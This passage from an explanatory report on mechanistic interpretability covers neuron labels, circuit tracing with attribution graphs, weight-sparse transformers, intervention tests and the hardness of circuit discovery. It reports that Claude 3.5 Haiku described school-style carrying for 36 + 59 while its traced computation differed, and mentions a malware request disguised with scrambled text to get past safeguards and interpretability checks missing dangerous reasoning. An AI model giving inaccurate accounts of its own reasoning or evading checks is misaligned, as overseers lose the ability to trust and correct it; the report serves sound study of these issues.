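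Part of the dispute comes from judging neurons by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

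This fits Cammarata's remark, quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that a neuron is "less about what it sees than about what it does". Even so, a single label doesn't fully describe a neuron. The label "John" describes the neuron's effect well, but someone who sees the neuron active can't tell from it whether the text is about passwords or the Bible.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes between layers. In Kimi K3, this list has 7,168 numbers, and the experts in a single layer have about 2.75 million neurons that all write to it. That is about 384 neurons per number, so their outputs have to overlap. There is less need to save space among the neurons themselves, and she argues that interference everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right,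 Cammarata can be right about neurons while sparse autoencoders remain useful for the residual stream.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already weakened the case for always training a second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The case for reading neurons directly therefore doesn't depend on Cammarata's percentages or his account of how the neurons developed.

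### What a label for every neuron would leave out

Labeling every neuron correctly doesn't necessarily show how a network's output will change when its input does. In the tiny ranking network, the neuron h1 is active when a page has more than two matching words per click, and h2 is active when it has fewer than four. Both labels are exact, and neither neuron has a second meaning. But the labels don't show that an extra matching word lowers Page A's score, because that depends on how strongly each neuron reacts to the extra word and on the weights, 2 and 3, that combine the neurons' outputs.

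Nanda worries most about combinations of this kind. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. An inspector who checked the labels one at a time would pass both neurons.

Researchers can't check every combination of neurons. For each token, Kimi K3 uses about 49,000 of the expert neurons in a single layer, and these form 1.2 billion pairs. Real tasks often use larger groups, which are far more numerous. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could at least make sense of the group after finding it.

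Some groups of neurons are small enough to study. Arora and colleagues used about 100 neurons to control how a model made verbs agree with their subjects. They found these neurons by using gradients to measure influence on the output, and a list of neuron labels cannot replace that measurement. Labels also leave out attention, which moves information between tokens, so even a complete and correct set would not show how a name in the first line of a prompt affected the last word of the answer.

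## How do researchers trace one answer through a large model?

To find out how neurons or features contributed to an answer, researchers have to measure how the parts of the network affect one another while it produces that answer. The best-known method for large language models is circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much, for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

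### Building a copy with readable parts

The researchers begin by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, on the activations of the model they want to study. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the numbers that come out of a layer's neurons from the numbers that go in, rather than rebuilding one set of activations. Because it imitates a step of the computation, the researchers can replace the neurons with it.

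"Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and can add to the output of that layer's neurons and of every later layer's. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the two steps are:

features at layer ℓ: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

predicted output of layer ℓ's neurons: ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ · a_1 + D_2→ℓ · a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

E and D are tables of weights learned during training. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

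Letting features write to later layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues had trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version combined them into features at layer 1, and the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, and if the original model works that way, the shorter graph leaves that out.

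Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing. For Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion weights, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 3,844 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or 20 days on eight of them. Researchers do this once per model and can then trace as many prompts as they like.

Researchers replace all the neurons with the features to build a "replacement model", which keeps the original's attention layers. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so it often picks a different next token from the original. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's choice in about 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out easy cases.

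To trace an answer, the researchers correct the replacement model for the prompt that produced it. They run the original model on that prompt and, at each layer, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes". The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on every other token, and the divisors that keep the model's numbers to a standard size. Both stay at their values from the original run.

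*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original because the error nodes make up for everything the transcoder fails to capture. The exact match therefore doesn't show that the transcoder works well. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would match, with all of the computation in its error nodes.

### Drawing the graph and cutting it down

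Freezing attention makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication:

edge = activation of the source feature × effective weight from source to target

The effective weight adds up every route from the source to the target that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention that carry information from an earlier word. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so the edge between them is 2. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 1.8 and an error node 0.7, the "Austin" feature receives 4.5 in total and becomes active if that is above its threshold.

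The contributions always add up exactly, as they did when the ranking network's input variables were multiplied by their gradients. They also share that method's weakness of describing only the case in hand. Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. So an edge of 2 describes well what "Texas" contributed on this prompt, but it predicts less reliably what would happen without "Texas".

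Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the researchers prune most of them. They ignore plus and minus signs and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the invented example, "Texas" then accounts for 44% of the input to "Austin". If a "Dallas" feature accounts for 75% of the input to "Texas", it has a 33% share in "Austin" by that route. A node's influence on the answer is the total over all routes of every length. If A is the table of scaled edges and I the identity matrix, the totals are

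A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

which a computer can work out directly. The researchers keep the nodes that together hold about 80% of the influence. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500.

Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so the researchers group them by hand. In one test, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The researchers merged three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only its first letter, D, matters for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case. The boxes in the finished diagrams therefore depend on the researchers' judgement of what matters for the prompt.

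### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attribution graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text. Both methods would give the same answer, so the output alone can't show which one the model used.

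In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then both activate "say Austin" features. The labels are rough. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in the state, which has little to do with its role here.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

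The researchers also replaced the middle step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to change its answer in this way. The researchers made similar swaps with places that aren't American states, and some of these needed stronger activations.

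The swap is good evidence that the "Texas" features help determine the answer, but not that they determine it alone. The graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, leaves out the shortcut and presents the model as combining facts instead of repeating a memorised response. To suppress features, the researchers had to push them well below zero, because switching them off often changed too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

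### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers can check features more thoroughly on addition, because they can try every problem in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

For 36 + 59, researchers found two main routes running in parallel. One estimates the sum by combining features for "about 36" and "about 60" into a feature for "about 92". The other handles only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The answer will still be right if the estimate is off by as much as four.

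The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised table. The model needs such entries because a feature only adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose one feature detected every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, so that it was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The input totals for these two sums, added together, equal those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four numbers. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, such as the table entries, between the two numbers and their sum.

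Interventions mostly confirmed the two routes. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit without changing the approximate size, and the model confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

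The same table entry was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year in "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so to predict the year of volume 36, the model has to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This method, taught in schools, gives the right answer, but it differs from the one the researchers had traced. When they traced the "95" in this longer conversation, they saw the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from text that people had written, while training separately shaped how it adds. A user who asks a chatbot to explain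 its answer may get a correct method that the model did not use.

Labelling features was difficult even for addition. The researchers first looked only at example texts and mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. They found the mistake by checking the full set of 10,000 sums. Researchers have no such complete set for features about refusing a request or recognising a name.

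### How much of an answer the method captures

The researchers' own figures show how partial the graphs are. The table gives the results for the largest transcoder they trained for each model.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in predicting the neurons' output | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

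An error at one layer affects everything after it, so the unexplained share of an answer can be much larger than these percentages. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or words rather than error nodes, measured one step at a time. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. A representative graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence on that answer began in error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

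Pruning the graph leaves out more of the computation. For one acronym prompt, the default setting cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The hand-drawn diagrams are smaller still. The researchers deliberately didn't score them, because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

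Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes from that quarter. Anthropic estimated that understanding one graph takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt is only tens of words long.

The Dallas graph is a real finding about one sentence, but treating it as typical would be a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about using the method for safety checks. They think it might catch dangerous reasoning by luck, but that there is a very significant chance it would miss it. A check that finds nothing dangerous should therefore reassure people only slightly.

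### What an attribution graph leaves out

The most serious gap in the 2025 method comes from freezing attention. A graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. For example, the model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found that word. Earlier research on simpler models had already identified the mechanism, in which attention looks for a word that previously followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question and skipped the step in which the model picked out 1945.

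Later in 2025 Anthropic extended the method to cover this. The score that decides how much one token draws on another depends on multiplying the features at one position by the features at the other, so researchers can split it into a contribution from each pair of features. This is difficult because there are so many pairs. If each token has 235 active features, a single attention head has about 55,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. A research group called OpenMOSS took another approach, training readable replacements for the attention layers as well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers these fuller graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and has redrawn the Dallas example with attention included.

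Graphs also show only active features, but an answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and that the names of well-known people suppress them. The model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan partly because those features are off. The researchers discovered this by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, they would have had to guess which of nearly 30 million inactive features mattered.

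The transcoder can fail on unusual text. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled words and erratic capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal's source. This failure matters because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

Long outputs are another problem. Each graph explains one token, so tracing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 graphs. A well-chosen graph can still reveal something about a longer passage. When Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line of a couplet with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", the graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the line. In a sample of 25 other poems, the researchers switched on features for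 a different final word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, and they chose which token to trace. Anthropic said that tracing the thousands of words of reasoning that newer models write would need a better method and perhaps help from AI.

Researchers have the most trouble using these graphs to find rules that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word fits, so a circuit found on one prompt may use different features on the next.

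Researchers can read the transcoder's weights directly, without any prompt, but many of the largest weights connect features that never appear together in real text, so they have no effect on what the model does. The researchers filtered these out by counting pairs more heavily when they are often active together. This works badly when one feature suppresses another, because the two are never active together. They got a clear general picture only for narrow subjects such as addition.

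### Open tools and the models people have traced

Outsiders could not use the original tools because Claude's weights are closed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library, along with a page on Neuronpedia where anyone can type a prompt and get a graph. The library worked with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which have roughly 2 billion and 1 billion weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI, then jointly published replications and extensions. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used GPT-2 Small, an older model, because researchers already knew how it handles the task being studied.

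A university group can now train a transcoder. In a June 2026 talk, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse described CLT-Forge, an open library that can train a cross-layer transcoder with 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B on eight GPUs. The same month, *DifFRACT* extended the method to image generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

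Researchers have also begun to automate the slow manual work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) used language models to label the features and sort them into groups, the step that nobody could automate in 2025. The results were useful, but the test covered only one traced model and 15 reference graphs. The program also did not use information about where in the prompt a feature was active or which features fed into which, though a human would look at both.

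Researchers may not always need the transcoder. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoder features did substantially better than raw neurons on every measure they tried, although they still expected graphs of neurons to be useful. In January 2026 Arora and colleagues found that neurons can describe a computation just as sparsely, which makes the demanding first step of training a transcoder look less necessary. Researchers would still have to measure the edges, prune the graph and work out what the remaining parts do together.

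The openly available graphs are still for small models such as Qwen3-1.7B. Kimi K3 has about 1,600 times as many weights. The largest language model in these studies is probably Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a lightweight model even in 2024, though Anthropic hasn't published its size. Goodfire's work on Kimi K3 interprets its neurons but doesn't trace an answer through them.

### Training a model that is easier to trace

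Circuit tracing tries to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle during training. Their models, in which most weights are zero, solved the task of closing a Python string with the right quotation mark. They were trained like ordinary language models, except that after each training step the program kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero. The limit on nonzero weights started loose and tightened during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons.

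The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it while they held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

The complete circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in the earliest layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string is about to end, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there, so the model closes the string with the same kind of mark. This account explains why attention goes where it does, which the original attribution graphs do not. It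 also has no error nodes, because its parts belong to the model itself rather than to an imperfect copy.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. This method can miscount because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, which is less than the average for a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would omit the second closing bracket on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

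These are some of the clearest explanations anyone has produced for part of a language model, but the researchers picked the three circuits by hand because the circuits looked simple. Each took about a day of work, and they could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Finding a circuit without knowing the task in advance would be harder. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them, so a patient person might be able to work out which ones matter. Those of the bracket circuit have hundreds, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it that way.

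The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. GPUs multiply full tables of numbers quickly but gain little speed when zeros are scattered through them. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones, and hope instead to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Researchers might then use patterns they find in those models to decide what to look for in bigger ones.

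OpenAI would also like to extract sparse circuits from existing models. In a first attempt, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to apply that change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

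Since then, researchers have done more to study small sparse models in depth than to scale them up. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), from July, tried to explain single weights instead of whole circuits. One weight can take part in many circuits, so an explanation that holds across all of them is more useful than one that fits a single task. The attempt succeeded for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary models. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, researchers still struggle to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Kimi K3 uses more than 1,000 times that many for every token.

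## How can anyone tell whether such a trace is correct?

A trace is a hypothesis about which parts of the network caused the answer. The standard test is an intervention, in which researchers change one of those parts, run the network again and check whether the answer changes as the hypothesis implies. The swap of "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a test of this kind.

Recording a network's activations isn't enough to show that a trace is correct. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. The activations in one layer might predict refusals without causing them, because other information in an earlier layer affects both. If researchers change those activations and the chatbot then refuses more or less often, the activations do have an effect. This result is established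 only for the conditions the researchers tested, and the network may also produce refusals in other ways.

### Removing a part and copying one in

The simplest intervention is ablation, which usually means setting an activation to zero. In the ranking network, Page B scores 21, with h1 at 0 and h2 at 7. Ablating h2 lowers the score to 0. But both neurons are then at zero, which otherwise happens only for a page with no clicks and no matching words, so no real page with a click would put the network in this state. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for studying the models that score chatbots' answers, warns about zeroing for this reason. Some researchers substitute the neuron's average activation instead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

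They generally prefer activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. For example, an engineer runs the prompt "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about where something is, so the patch doesn't disturb how the model handles English. But patching also misses any part of the model that does the same thing in both runs. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's would miss whatever makes the model answer with a country at all.

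The direction of the copying matters too. Copying from a run with the wrong answer into a run with the right one tests whether a part is necessary. If it is, the right answer should disappear. Copying the other way tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree, using an example in which part C depends on parts A and B.

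| | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil A alone in a good run | Right answer lost | Right answer kept |
| Restore A alone in a bad run | Answer still wrong | Right answer restored |

An engineer who only spoils parts would miss A and B in the right-hand column, and one who only restores parts would miss A and B in the left-hand column.

Sufficiency is also easy to overrate. In an invented example from the same paper, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Restoring that neuron's value is enough to restore the answer, but that value already depends on what the head copied. In the extreme case, copying the output of the last layer always restores the answer but doesn't show how the model computed it.

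### How a backup hides an important part

Real networks contain parts that can take over for each other. GPT-2 Small should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", and certain attention heads copy that name to the output. When researchers ablate one of these heads, another head that normally does little starts copying the name.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss from removing a head. At that rate, if the first head adds 10 points to the score for "Mary", removing it would lower the score by only 3 points, which understates the head's effect. An engineer can't simply scale the result up, because the amount of compensation varies from one input to another.

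One remedy is to remove the suspected backup at the same time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent experiment in mice. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced the area in both halves, it did not recover before the mouse had to act. Silencing one half alone could not have revealed that each half could restore the other. Another remedy, path patching, changes only what a part sends to one chosen target. If the engineer changes only what the head sends directly to the output, the backup still receives the head's normal signal, so the change does not trigger it.

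### Circuits that fail on slightly different inputs

Researchers often check a whole circuit by fixing everything outside it and seeing whether the circuit still gives the model's answer on a set of examples. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) asked how reliable this check is. They worked with small image-recognition networks, for which a verification program can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a region, including untested ones.

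They joined a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both received the same image. The program then had to prove that no small change to the image could make their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The table compares circuits found by the ordinary method, which tries sample images, with circuits built to pass the proof. The number of parts is averaged over 100 circuits.

| Images | Parts, ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that held up | Parts, proved circuit | Time to find a proved circuit |
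|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the ordinary circuits failed, although they had matched the network on the samples. Adding a few more parts usually fixed them, but this took minutes of computing even on these tiny networks, while the ordinary method takes less than a second. Verification programs can't yet handle leading models, so a claim that a circuit matches a language model still means only that it matched on the prompts tested.

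The result also depends on what the researchers replace the missing parts with. Hadad and colleagues first fixed those parts at zero or at their averages, then let them take any values the network could produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits held up.

### When several explanations fit

A circuit can match the network on every possible input and still have rivals that do equally well. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example that is small enough to count. A network receives two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

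- v1 passes on x2.
- v2 and v3 both pass on x1.
- v4 and v5 both output 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and 0 otherwise.
- v6 always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Since v2 and v3 cancel out, and so do v4 and v5, the output always equals x2.

There are 64 ways to keep some of the parts and remove the others, and 16 of them still give the right output every time. In five of these 16, every part kept is needed. One of the five keeps only v1, and the other four combine either v2 or v3 with either v4 or v5. These five support different explanations of how the network works. With v1, the network copies x2, while with v2 and v4 it works out x2 from x1 and whether the two inputs differ.

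Removal tests on the complete network don't settle which explanation is right. Removing any one of the first five parts spoils the output, so all five appear necessary, even though v1 is sufficient on its own. But flipping v2 reverses the output, which wouldn't happen if the network only copied x2 through v1. Both short explanations of the whole network are therefore wrong, and a correct one has to include the cancelling. Matching outputs left 16 candidates, and interventions can rule some of them out.

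Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the available evidence can narrow the candidates down to one. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues found that the methods of mechanistic interpretability don't guarantee identifiability, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026). Some researchers isolate a circuit and then work out what algorithm it carries out, while others propose an algorithm and look for it in the network. Neither order guarantees a single explanation, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) had already called this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits in language models, where different ways of analysing a model can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

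Having several surviving explanations is less of a problem than it sounds if they agree about what an engineer wants to know. Someone who only needs the toy network's output can use any of the 16, but someone who plans to edit v2 can't choose among them arbitrarily.

### Two dictionaries for the same network

Traces built from features have this problem one step earlier, because researchers have to choose a dictionary of features before they can draw a trace. The choice would be easy if one dictionary were complete and its entries could not be broken down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such a dictionary among eight for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

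Researchers first moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, it had supplied something that was missing. The tests showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, 657 features in a 1,536-feature dictionary had no close counterpart in a 768-feature one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

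Simply training bigger dictionaries doesn't solve this, because the training penalty tends to make them merge separate features. Suppose a model stores "German" and "scientist" as two directions at right angles. Describing a German scientist with both features at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can do it at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41, so training favors the merged feature whenever the dictionary has room for it.

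To see whether this happens, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdown is far from exact, because the components captured only about 55% of the variation in the directions.

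Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. A trace with one box labelled "Einstein" may therefore describe the same computation as a trace with separate boxes for "scientist" and "German". It would be a mistake to treat the number of boxes, or the borders between them, as a finding about the model.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

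Researchers usually judge a dictionary by whether short descriptions of its features predict when those features are active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control by applying the same test to a network that had learned nothing.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In some copies, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the real and the random models. For 100 features from each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which marked words had activated that feature.

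In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. Only a model that received fresh noise in place of each word scored close to chance. A random network still turns the same word into much the same pattern each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "ship". The description "the word ship" is then accurate even though the network was never trained.

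The control shows that a high average score alone is not good evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. As Heap and colleagues say, it does not show that dictionaries for trained models capture nothing the model learned. They also found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, the features of later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few words.

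Tests that involve the model's output are harder to pass this way. Tigges and colleagues put guessed activations back into a model and repaired 73% of the damage. This measured whether the descriptions captured something the model uses to predict text. A random network predicts text terribly whatever activations it is given, so it has no predictive performance to repair.

### Why nobody can promise the smallest circuit

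Researchers prefer small circuits because people can read them. Testing every possible circuit would take far too long, even for modest diagrams. The acronym graph that Ameisen and colleagues pruned to 55 nodes has about 36 quadrillion subsets, and a computer checking a million a second would need more than 1,100 years to test them all.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many versions of the problem, no method can reliably avoid most of that work unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard or worse, so any fast method that always worked would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Finding a circuit that is guaranteed to be nearly the smallest is generally hard too.

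These results concern the worst case, and engineers already work with similar ones. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training even a two-layer network with just two input variables is NP-hard. Companies still train networks with trillions of weights because they need good weights, not the best possible ones. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) remarks that an older theorem of this kind does not imply that every network people want to train is hard to train. The comparison with circuits is imperfect, because anyone can test whether a trained network performs well, but a researcher who has found a circuit of 40 parts may not know whether one with 10 exists.

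Researchers can also settle for a weaker guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is much easier to find a circuit that works and contains at least one part it can't do without, which takes roughly 20 checks for a network of a million parts. But even a stricter guarantee, that no single part can be removed, can mislead. In the toy network, a program that starts with all six parts and tries removing them one at a time removes v6 and then stops. The circuit would fail if any one of the remaining five were removed, but it would still work if four of them were removed together.

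Hadad and colleagues measured this gap on their small networks. They looked for small groups of parts such that every working circuit must include at least one part from each group, then used these groups to calculate a size that a working circuit could not be smaller than. That calculation is also NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it. In some runs, the one-at-a-time method had already found a circuit of that size, so the circuit was provably among the smallest possible. Worst-case hardness did not prevent this on small networks, but that is little evidence about a model the size of Kimi K3.

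A circuit with unnecessary components is harder to read but not necessarily wrong. The complexity results are a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that an explanation is the shortest possible, but much less of a problem for someone checking whether a given explanation is true.

### Comparing explanations without writing them down

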